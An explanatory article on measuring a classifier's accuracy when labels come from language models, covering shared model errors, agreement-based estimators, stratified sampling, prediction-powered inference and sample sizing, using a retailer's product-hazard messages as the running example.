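GPT-5.6 Luna could label all of the retailer's 100,000 monthly messages for about $24, while an employee would need 56 hours to label 10,000 of them. But a classifier's score against a model's labels measures how often the two agree, which is the same as accuracy only if the model is always right. If the model labels 92% of a test set correctly, a classifier that is right about every message will score 92%, and one that gives the same labels as the model, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

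TypeSafe's launch evaluation of Jev has this weakness. Tang and Zheng report that its reference was the average answer of two leading language models. That average keeps any mistakes the two models share, and it can be an answer that neither gave. If one model puts the probability of a hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, a classifier that answers 0.5 matches the average.

Almeida writes that Jev has "similar levels of intelligence" to existing language models on tasks of this kind. Agreement with two such models is evidence that Jev gives similar answers, but it can't show where Jev is more accurate, because every difference from their average counts against Jev.

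For some buyers, similar answers are enough. A company that is happy with how a language model routes its support tickets only needs to know whether a cheaper model would route them the same way. The retailer, however, needs to know how many hazards its classifier misses, including those that a language model would miss too.

### A dataset labelled by a small model

The Typed Decisions dataset has 1,600 invented cases from customer service, invoice processing, security incidents and the monitoring of AI agents. Each case comes with five questions, so the 400 test cases contain 2,000 decisions. According to *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026), a small language model with roughly four billion parameters answered every question three times, with some randomness, and the average of the three answers became the label.

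The dataset card, which documents the dataset, gives figures to compare a score with. Always choosing the most common answer scores 52.0%. A model with perfect information about the hidden factors used to generate the cases would score 70.4%. A fresh answer from the labelling model agrees with a label built from its other answers 73.5% of the time.

Laya Typed-Decisions, a specialist model fine-tuned on the dataset's 1,200 training cases, scored 76.7% in Nandakishore's test. According to the card, a score much above 0.75 is a sign that a model "has learned the teacher's quirks rather than the task". The teacher is the model that labelled the data.

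Laya matches the labelling model better than the labelling model matches itself, which can happen when the labelling model's answers vary. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the labelling model answers A 80% of the time. The majority of three answers is then A 89.6% of the time, so a model that always answers A matches the majority that often. A new answer from the labelling model matches it only 73.8% of the time, because the new answer is sometimes B. A score above 73.5% therefore shows only that a model predicts the labelling model's usual answer well.

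That usual answer may be wrong. The card describes a labelling model that overlooked a duplicate invoice, so a classifier that notices the duplicate loses a point. The 70.4% is better evidence of quirks than the 73.5%, because a model can beat it only by predicting something in the labels that the hidden factors don't determine, which could be a detail of the text or a habit of the labelling model.

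Other results on the card complicate its rule. Jev scored 72.7%, and meraGPT's Decider 1 scored 76.8% without any training on these four workflows, so Decider 1 can't have learned the labelling model's quirks from the dataset, though it may already have had similar ones. Nandakishore declines to rank Laya against Jev, and these scores don't show which is right more often.

People still quote such scores as accuracy. A guide from Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning models, reports that training raised one small model from 36% to 73% on Typed Decisions and a larger one from 33% to 78%. By the card's rule, the larger model's score is the more suspicious of the two, although it looks better.

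Nandakishore preregistered most of the study, fixing the analysis before seeing the results, but the run that gave 76.7% came earlier. One preregistered test used Laya's probabilities to decide which answers to accept without review. Nandakishore chose a threshold to keep errors below 10% of the accepted answers, but on new cases 14.0% of the accepted answers were errors. Preregistration prevents a researcher from quietly choosing a better threshold afterwards, but it doesn't improve the labels, so an "error" in this test is still a disagreement with a small language model.

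Nandakishore also wrote 120 claims about 24 invented documents from the same four fields and had Laya judge whether the documents supported them. Laya was right on 61.7% of the claims, compared with 85.8% of the dataset's own yes-or-no questions. The two tasks differ and one person wrote all the claims, so the gap is only weak evidence that much of Laya's score on the dataset came from features of the dataset.

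### Models make the same mistakes

A stronger labelling model would make fewer mistakes, but the classifier might share most of those that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

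Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and people choose them too. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to label with the best model available. Kim and colleagues also scored models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. This exaggerated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

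A vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but without the correct answers nobody can tell which model that is.

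Jev gives no written reasoning, but language models that do can still share its most confident mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used texts that people had rated against written criteria. They took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets of ratings and checked how three language models had answered on the same 84 items. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that independent errors would have produced 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating.

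If one of those language models had supplied the reference labels, nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes would have counted as correct. Some of them may not be real mistakes, because raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that several people had rated. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident mistakes made by Perplexity's Decider, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent.

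Models can also be too lenient in the same way. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on students' faulty programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, their overall accuracy still looked high.

If a share $g$ of a model's feedback is valid, and a judge accepts a share $v^+$ of valid items and rejects a share $v^-$ of invalid ones, the judge will report that the share of valid feedback is

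$$g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

Among the feedback writers that people checked, the best gave valid feedback 95.4% of the time and the worst 86.5%. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback ($v^+ = 0.96$) and rejects 25% of invalid feedback ($v^- = 0.25$) would mark 95.0% and 93.2% of their feedback as valid, which shrinks a gap of nearly nine points to less than two. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges called it invalid raised this to 30.9%, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

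These judges are at least a generation old, and newer ones may be less lenient. The retailer would still have to measure $v^-$ for its own labelling model, which requires messages with correct labels.

### Estimating accuracy without any true labels

Statisticians have long tried to estimate error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) did so for doctors who had assessed the same patients. They used a latent class model, which treats the true label as unobserved and finds the error rates that best explain the doctors' agreements and disagreements. The calculation can start from the majority vote. It estimates each doctor's error rates against that vote, recalculates each patient's probable label with more weight on the reliable doctors, and repeats both steps using the new labels until the estimates stop changing.

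A simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose three classifiers label the same messages, each is as accurate on hazards as on harmless messages, and their errors are independent. If classifier $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, then classifiers $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

which can be rewritten as $2c_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$. Three classifiers give three such equations, and solving them for the first classifier's accuracy gives

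$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2c_{12}-1)(2c_{13}-1)}{2c_{23}-1}}$$

The negative root also fits the data, but it describes three classifiers that are wrong more often than right. Choosing the positive root therefore requires assuming that the classifiers are better than chance.

Suppose classifiers A and B are truly right on 90% of 1,000 messages and C on 95%. If all errors are independent, A and B are both wrong on about 10 messages. In the table's second case, A and B are similar language models and are both wrong on 80, while C's errors remain independent of theirs:

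| | All errors independent | A and B share most errors |
|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 820 | 960 |
| A and C agree | 860 | 860 |
| B and C agree | 860 | 860 |
| Estimated accuracy of A and B | 90% | 98% |
| Estimated accuracy of C | 95% | 87.5% |

In the first case, the formula recovers the true accuracies from agreement alone. In the second, it makes the two weaker classifiers look nearly perfect and ranks the best one last, because it counts every agreement between A and B as evidence that both are right. Nothing in the data shows this error, since three unknown accuracies can reproduce three agreement rates exactly. A fourth classifier might expose the problem, but if three of the four are similar language models, the one that differs from them may be right.

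Hui and Walter (1980) needed only two diagnostic tests, as long as both were used on two populations with different rates of the disease. There are six unknowns: the disease rate in each population and, for each test, the share of ill people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears. Each population provides three independent figures, so there are as many figures as unknowns. The retailer could apply two classifiers to messages about kettles and messages about clothing. Each classifier would have to be equally good on both kinds of message, though, and it would not be if it recognized burns more easily than allergic reactions. The two classifiers' errors would also still have to be independent of each other.

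Another cheap idea is to ask one model the same question many times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgements to test it. Seven open-weight models judged 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three different prompts. If the correlation between a model's repeated judgements of the same item is $\rho$, then $N$ judgements are worth only

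$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the 150 items from the benchmark's balanced half, $\rho$ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.81 and 1.07. At a correlation of 0.50, even a million judgements would be worth no more than two.

Zhang and Martinez used a standard latent class model, which assumes that the models' errors are independent, to estimate how often each model accepted a wrong answer in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. In all 42, the latent class model's 95% interval missed the rate calculated from human labels, and its estimate of the total error rate was too low.

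They propose a beta-binomial model instead. It gives each item its own probability of being accepted, drawn from a beta distribution, and adds a parameter for the correlation. If judgements are independent, three per item are enough to determine the error rates. If the correlation is unknown, four judgements per item can leave two solutions, and five are enough in almost all cases. On the balanced items, the new model's 95% intervals for prevalence and for wrongly accepted answers contained the true values 90% of the time.

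That is a large improvement, but it doesn't reveal consistent mistakes. If a language model labels the message about the phone whose back no longer closes as harmless ten times out of ten, its answers look the same as those for a message that really is harmless. Zhang and Martinez show that when all repeated judgements of an item agree, no number of them is enough to determine the error rates. They also needed human labels to find out which of their two models worked.

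### The No-Data Algorithm

In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2025) proposes testing a labelling model by challenging it to show that it understands the labels. The method, called the No-Data Algorithm, borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret without revealing it. The algorithm needs no labelled examples, but the user must supply a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine the label.

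Suppose the retailer's rubric asks whether a product failed and whether somebody could be injured. For each customer message, the labelling model has to come up with a similar message and a label for it. Given the kettle whose handle came off, it might offer "The lid fell off my teapot and hot tea ran down my arm". A second program, the verifier, then picks one of two challenges at random:

- In the first, it checks the structure of the new message, which must contain parts that match the relevant parts of the original on every criterion.
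- In the second, it checks that the whole rubric gives the same results for both messages.

The labelling model can't change its message once it knows the challenge. A model that doesn't understand the label might prepare for one challenge but not for both, and de Wynter puts its chance of getting through a round at one in four. After $r$ rounds, the chance that it has escaped detection is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^r$$

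or about 1.6% after three rounds. The random choice of challenge doesn't by itself explain this figure, because a model that could always pass one of the two would survive half the rounds. The bound therefore also requires such a model to need some luck with the challenge it gets.

The algorithm repeats this for every message and reports how often the labelling model succeeded. If the model fails on a message, the algorithm reverses that message's label with a probability the user sets.

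A high success rate is weaker evidence than it appears from the formula, because the proof assumes that the true label follows from the rubric and a rule for combining its criteria. De Wynter acknowledges that if users write their own approximate rubric, the guarantee applies only to that rubric. For example, if the retailer's criteria leave out allergic reactions, a labelling model could pass every round and still mislabel the watch strap that gave a child a rash.

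Someone also has to decide whether each criterion holds. If the verifier uses another language model for this, both models may make the same mistake. For example, both might classify a phone whose back no longer closes as posing no risk of injury. The labelling model could then offer a complaint about a loose phone case as a match, and the verifier would accept it.

The success rate also has the same weakness as accuracy when a category is rare. A labelling model that succeeded on every harmless message and failed on every hazard would still have a success rate of 98%. De Wynter's result on the accuracy of the final labels assumes a test set with equal numbers in both categories, which the retailer can't assemble without already knowing which messages report hazards.

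The algorithm may still help reject a labelling model that can't apply a rubric at all, for instance in a language with few speakers and little labelled data. De Wynter tried it on West Frisian.

### Where model labels help

Model labels are useful for choosing which items people should look at. Given 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, a judge like those in Jain and colleagues' study would reject about 56, of which about 19 would really be invalid. Somebody who read only the rejected items would find that about one in three was invalid, compared with one in 13 overall. But the judge would accept the other 56 invalid items, so screening collects examples quickly but doesn't give a reliable count.

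Disagreement between two models is also a good guide to items worth checking. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) describes a dataset whose messages and labels were written by a language model. A second pass labelled each message without seeing the intended label, and only messages whose two labels matched were kept. This filter removes many careless errors, but not those that both passes make. Another model, from a different family, later disputed 3.5% of the labels on 1,065 test items. Khan and Misri's fine-tuned classifier disagreed with the recorded label on 39.9% of the disputed items and 12.2% of the rest.

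The retailer's staff should therefore read disputed messages first, but they shouldn't assume that the others are fine. In Khan and Misri's test set, about 37 items were disputed, and they accounted for only about 15 of the classifier's roughly 140 apparent errors. Nobody checked by hand whether the classifier or the label was wrong in these cases.

A model can also draft labels for people to confirm or correct. This saves typing, and the model's short note on why a message might be a hazard can draw attention to a sentence that a tired reader would skip. But an employee who sees "no hazard" already filled in may read less carefully. To find out how much the drafts influence them, the staff can label a random part of the test set without drafts and compare how often they find hazards with and without them.

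The draft labels shouldn't come from the classifier under test or a closely related model, because any mistakes that people fail to correct would count in the classifier's favour. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company are especially likely to share mistakes. Even with drafts from an unrelated model, a person has to make the final decision on every label that counts as correct, unless the retailer also has enough human labels to measure and correct for the model's errors.

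## How many examples need human labels, and which ones?

Suppose the retailer's staff label 100 random messages and find that a classifier is right on 90 of them. Another 100 messages might have given 86 or 94. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the staff repeated the sampling many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the classifier's true accuracy. For 90 out of 100, the range is about 83% to 94%.

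### Error bars for small samples

This interval comes from a formula that Wilson published in 1927. If the classifier is right on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ messages, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Evaluators who report error bars usually use a simpler formula, the normal approximation:

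$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The formula gives 84% to 96% here. It assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the observed score. Both steps work poorly with few messages or with scores close to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 20,000 tests of 100 questions each, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

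The normal approximation fails worst when the classifier makes no mistakes on the test. It then gives 100% with no margin of error, although the true error rate can still be above zero, as with the 63 contract checks. For 100 messages, all classified correctly, Wilson's formula gives 96.3% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, for which the evaluator assumes every accuracy is equally likely and then updates on the results. The Bayesian approach also works for F1, which isn't an average of right and wrong answers. The evaluator adds one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix, draws a few thousand plausible matrices from the resulting distribution, and calculates F1 for each.

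### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose classifier A is right on 460 of 500 messages and classifier B on 450. Both saw the same messages and probably struggled with the same ones, so the staff can estimate A's lead more precisely with a paired interval, which uses the difference on each message. If only A was right on 14 messages and only B on 4, the paired interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. If the classifiers were equally accurate, the 18 disagreements would split at least this unevenly only 3% of the time. Treating the two results as unrelated would give an interval from −1.5 to 5.5 points, which is too wide to rule out that B is better.

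The other 482 labels didn't help show which classifier is better. Since both classifiers can process the whole month cheaply, the staff could find every message on which the two disagree, perhaps 3,600 of the 100,000, and label a random 100 of those. If A is right on 78, it leads by about 1.4 to 2.5 points over the whole month. This range is narrower and takes a fifth as many labels, but it doesn't show how accurate either classifier is.

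### Messages that come in groups

These formulas assume that the staff draw each message independently. If they instead pick 40 products and read five messages about each, the messages about the same product may all be easy or all be hard to classify. To find the equivalent number of independent messages, the staff divide the total by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of messages per product and $\rho$ is the correlation between the classifier's results within a product. The same formula applies to a model's repeated judgements of one item. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 3, so the 200 messages are equivalent to about 67 independent ones.

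*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how drawing problems from fewer question templates affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test with many variants of each template. The score's standard deviation from draw to draw was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Ordinary confidence intervals didn't get any wider, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

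The loss was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, where taking all 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation by about 25%. Because the loss varies between datasets, the retailer has to estimate $\rho$ from its own earlier tests. If $\rho$ is high, the staff should add products rather than messages per product. On GSM-Symbolic, for example, going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

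Drawing messages at random from the whole month avoids the problem for claims about that month, but the number of products in the sample still matters for claims about next month, when a different kettle may be faulty.

### Why recall needs so many labels

At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 500 messages contains about 10 hazards. If the classifier catches 9 of them, measured recall is 90%, but the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. The safety team could be missing anywhere from 40 to 800 hazards a month. The other 490 labels help estimate the false-positive rate but not recall.

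To estimate a recall of 90% to within three points, the staff would need about 384 hazards. To find them by random sampling, they would have to read about 19,200 messages, which would take 107 hours at 20 seconds each.

Labeling only the messages the classifier flagged finds many hazards, since 27% of them are hazards, but it can't measure recall. If 81 of 300 random flagged messages are hazards, precision is between 22% and 32%, which is precise enough for planning the safety team's work. Recall also depends on how many of the 93,300 unflagged messages are hazards, and the staff have read none of those. If 0.2% of them are hazards, recall is about 90%, but if 1% are, it is about 66%.

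Labelling a handful of unflagged messages isn't enough either. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) evaluates a classifier that sorts passages from online platforms' terms and conditions. A person labelled 60 passages that the classifier had assigned to a category and 15 that it hadn't, and the paper acknowledges that those 15 reveal little about recall. Even if the retailer's staff found no hazards in 15 unflagged messages, up to 18% of all unflagged messages could still be hazards.

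### Sampling by score

If the classifier returns probabilities, the staff can use them to decide where to look. In stratified sampling, they divide the messages into groups (strata) by score, label a random sample from each group, and weight the results by the size of the group. Suppose they label 2,900 messages in this way:

| Group | Messages | Labelled | Hazards found | Messages each label represents | Estimated hazards |
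|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,700 | 300 | 81 | 22.3 | 1,809 |
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 600 | 18 | 8.3 | 150 |
| Low score | 88,300 | 2,000 | 1 | 44.2 | 44 |

The estimated recall is 1,809 / (1,809 + 150 + 44), or 90%. Without the weights, the staff would count 81 flagged hazards out of 100 and report a recall of 81%.

Balancing the test set by category causes a similar problem. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to aim for a balanced human-labelled set, which ensures enough examples of each category. But on a set with equal numbers of hazards and harmless messages, the retailer's classifier would have a precision of 95% instead of 27%, so the staff would need to weight those results too.

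The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for reporting recall under that law and explains that a bad classifier only makes the sampling less efficient, because people still decide every label. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) likewise derives validity from random sampling within the groups and correct weights, so the scores don't have to be calibrated.

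With this design, the recall estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 2.8 points. A simple random sample of 2,900 messages would have a standard error of 3.9 points, and it would need about twice as many messages to match the design's precision. The reduction in labeling can be greater. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares the two methods on a text classifier, dividing the texts into ten equal groups by score and sampling 60 from each. The spread of the recall estimates fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014 with sampling by group. The spread of the estimates of the classifier's precision fell only from 0.045 to 0.036.

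The recall estimate is least certain in the large group with low scores. The one hazard found in that group's sample represents an estimated 44 in the whole group, and finding a second would lower estimated recall from 90% to 88%. If the group's true hazard rate were at the upper end of its 95% interval, recall would be only 82%. This is why two thirds of the labels go to this group, even though almost all of its messages are harmless. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy"* suggests taking few samples from groups with very low prevalence, but even a low rate can mean many hazards in a group of 88,300 messages.

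Some developers leave out the weights because they can become very large, as in *Agile Modeling* (2023), which presents a tool for building image classifiers quickly. Developers can still use unweighted results to compare classifiers on one fixed set of images, but these results don't estimate recall on the whole population.

A classifier's own outputs can help determine which examples to label. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) groups examples using only these outputs and studies how to divide a labelling budget among the groups. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses the model's predictions to set each item's chance of selection when estimating performance on rare categories.

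*Dear Algo* (2026) describes weighted sampling in a deployed search and recommendation system. The system's developers wanted to check a model that had rated 48,876 results as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. Only 2,212 were rated irrelevant, so they oversampled this group, drawing 90 irrelevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 relevant results. Each irrelevant result in the sample therefore represents about 25 irrelevant results in the full set, and each relevant one represents about 361 relevant results. Because results shown to the same user may be similar, the developers calculated confidence intervals by resampling users rather than individual results.

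### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

A model can label all 100,000 messages for a few dollars, but it makes mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of human labels to measure those mistakes and correct for them. To estimate an average, such as the share of messages in a category, they add two terms:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

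The first is the mean of the model's labels $f$ over all $N$ messages. The second is the mean difference between the human label $y$ and the model's label on the $n$ messages that people also labelled.

Suppose the retailer wants to know what share of its 100,000 messages are complaints about delivery, and a model labels 41% of them that way. The staff label 400 random messages and find 168 delivery complaints (42%). On the same 400, the model misses 8 of those complaints and wrongly adds 12, so it counts 172 (43%). The mean difference between the staff's labels and the model's is −1 percentage point, so the corrected estimate for all the messages is 40%.

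The human labels alone would have given 42%, with an interval of 37% to 47%. The corrected interval is 38% to 42%, less than half as wide. The 400 messages happened to contain slightly too many delivery complaints, and the model's labels helped correct for that because they covered the whole month.

The method doesn't require an accurate model, but the messages people label must be a random sample from the same population as the rest. The staff must also choose the model and its prompt beforehand, without tuning the prompt to match those 400 labels. Mistakes in the human labels remain in the estimate. The formula is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have long used to combine a small survey with information about the whole population.

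The staff can estimate a classifier's accuracy in the same way by replacing "is this a delivery complaint?" with "was the classifier right?" They need a different model to answer that question for every message. If they used the classifier's own labels, it would appear to be right every time, and the estimate would be the same as one from the human labels alone.

### When the model's labels save little work

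The saving depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with a large supply of model labels and the best weighting, the number of human labels needed falls by roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the two. For two categories, their formulas give

$$R^2 = \frac{p\,(s-q)^2}{(1-p)\,q\,(1-q)}$$

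where $p$ is the prevalence, $s$ is the model's recall and $q$ is the share of messages it flags. The delivery model has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so $R^2$ is 0.80, and 200 human labels could do the work of 1,000. For the hazard classifier, which flags 6.7% of messages with a recall of 90%, $R^2$ is only 0.23.

With the original formula, using the hazard classifier's labels to estimate prevalence would make the interval about 58% wider than with human labels alone, because the correction has to remove 4,900 false alarms and a small sample measures their number imprecisely. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight that shrinks when the labels are uninformative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, even if the model is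 biased. With a weight of about 0.27, the hazard classifier's labels would reduce the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to about 770.

Real cases vary just as much. Chen, Guo and Li used a model to tell two kinds of pancreas cell apart ($R^2 = 0.97$), which cut the number of expert labels from 785 to 325 with only 500 unlabelled cells available. For average blood pressure ($R^2 = 0.26$), the number of measurements fell from 187 to 142. For melanoma, which appears in 1.8% of the skin images, the number of labels fell only from 1,334 to 1,296, although the model was reasonably good at ranking melanomas above harmless spots. The melanoma case is the closest to the retailer's hazards.

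Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same scarce human labels. For normally distributed data with $n$ human labels, the intervals improve only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels.

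The intervals can also become too narrow. In one of their experiments with 20 labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Estimating the weight on each half of the labels and applying it to the other half largely avoids this. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that gains from the weighted method are often small in practice, partly because a model may be good on most inputs and poor on the rest.

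### When some messages are likelier to get a human label

The basic formula gives every message the same chance of a human label. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, allow unequal chances, so their method can be combined with stratified sampling. They call it design-based supervised learning. It replaces each message's label with

$$g_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

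where $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label, $r_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the message and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the message had of being labelled.

Each message in the retailer's low-score group had a 2.3% chance of being read by a person (2,000 of 88,300). If the prediction is 0 and the reader finds a hazard, the corrected value is 88,300/2,000, or about 44, the same weight as in the table of score groups. If nobody reads the message, its value stays at 0. The average of the corrected values over all 100,000 messages estimates prevalence without bias, even if the predictions are bad.

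Every $\pi_i$ has to be known and greater than zero, so a team that never labels messages with low scores can't use the method. Egami and colleagues make the predictions with a second model, which they train on the language model's labels and on human labels from parts of the data other than the one being predicted.

They tested the method on 17 datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On a misinformation dataset, the language model was 77.6% accurate, and the prevalence estimated from its labels alone was off by nine points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

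*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) applies the method to a system that removes racial information from documents so that charging decisions can be race-blind. A language model checked 4,879 documents for details such as names and physical descriptions. A person then checked 103 of them. Each short document had a 3.8% chance of being chosen for this check, and each long one had a 0.7% chance. Knowing these probabilities made it possible to weight each human check correctly.

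Staff can also reduce labelling work by varying each example's chance of human review. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews in groups where the model predicts human ratings well and more where it predicts them badly. This saves the most work when the model's reliability differs greatly between groups and is high in the largest one.

### Judges, probabilities and early stopping

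Sometimes a team only needs to know whether an error rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test this with a language model as judge. They use human labels to estimate how often the judge detects real errors (its true-positive rate, TPR) and how often it objects to correct answers (its false-positive rate, FPR). A limit of $\alpha$ on the true error rate then becomes a limit on the errors the judge reports:

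$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

If the classifier's error rate must be below 10%, a judge that flags 90% of errors and 2% of correct answers should flag less than 10.8% of all answers. The test sets a stricter limit because the judge's two rates are estimates. With 500 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, a classifier would pass if the judge flagged less than about 9.5% of answers, which corresponds to a true error rate of 8.5%. A test on the 500 human labels alone would require a measured error rate below 7.8%, so using the judge makes it easier for a good classifier to pass.

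If the judge instead objected to 10% of correct answers, the limit would correspond to a true error rate of only 7.1%, and the retailer would do better without the judge. Feng and colleagues work out when a judge helps, and acknowledge that versions of prediction-powered inference often detect a good system more easily than their own test does. The advantage of their test is that it shows what is wrong with a judge, so a team can look for a better one.

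All these corrections can use a model's probabilities instead of its final labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two using three language models on three datasets. The task was to estimate how categories such as hate speech varied between groups of texts. Probabilities reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% with a correction like the original prediction-powered one. They reduced it by only 0.6% to 4.1% with design-based supervised learning, which already learns how to use the labels. Without any human correction, probabilities were better in only five of nine comparisons.

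Even with probabilities, the simpler correction gave larger errors than human labels alone for two of the three models on hate speech (5.8 and 5.6 points, compared with 5.2). Design-based supervised learning with probabilities gave smaller errors than human labels alone in all nine comparisons. Typed decision models return probabilities anyway, so the retailer should keep them.

A team may also want to stop labelling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals don't allow this, because recalculating after every batch gives the team many chances to stop when the interval happens to miss the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a sequence of intervals that, in 95% of cases, all contain the true value, so the team can stop at any time. The method is more likely to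 send an item to people when its human label is hard to predict, but it keeps every item's chance of being sent above a fixed minimum.

On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. Its flexibility requires extra labels, since a random sample with its size fixed in advance would need at most 385 for an ordinary interval of the same width. The retailer should therefore fix its sample size in advance if it can.

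### Sizing the sample from the decision

Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide before labelling how much agreement they need, based on what they will use the labels for. The retailer can turn this into a sample size. It should write down the lowest recall at which it would still use the classifier ($p_0$) and the recall it expects ($p_1$). To have about an 80% chance that the 95% interval lies above $p_0$ if the expectation is right, it needs roughly this many hazards:

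$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

With an expected recall of 90%, the answer depends almost entirely on the decision:

| Lowest acceptable recall | Hazards needed | Random messages to read | Time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 500 | 3 hours |
| 80% | 107 | 5,400 | 30 hours |
| 85% | 362 | 18,100 | 101 hours |

If the safety team currently hears about half of all hazards and only wants to know whether the classifier would do better, 500 random messages are probably enough. If the classifier catches 9 of 10 hazards, the interval for its recall is 60% to 98%, which is entirely above 50%. If the minimum acceptable recall is 80%, sampling by score could roughly halve the 5,400 messages to read. If the minimum is 85%, even half the reading would take more than a working week, so the retailer should first ask whether it would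 reject a classifier with a recall of 84%.

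## How much does the score depend on wording and on how many versions were tried?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which messages the staff label, but not for changes to the classifier. An LLM-based classifier is a model plus a prompt, and the prompt is easy to rewrite. A new wording can change the score by more than the width of the interval. If the staff try many wordings and report the best result, that score is also likely to be too high.

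### One rule in six wordings

*TypedBench* measures the effect of wording using 500 generated support tickets. A rule about urgency, anger and customer tier determines each ticket's correct priority. Before testing any model, the researchers wrote this rule in six ways. One wording lists numbered steps, for example, and another puts all the conditions into one long sentence. Every model answered every ticket under each wording.

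| Model | Median accuracy | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
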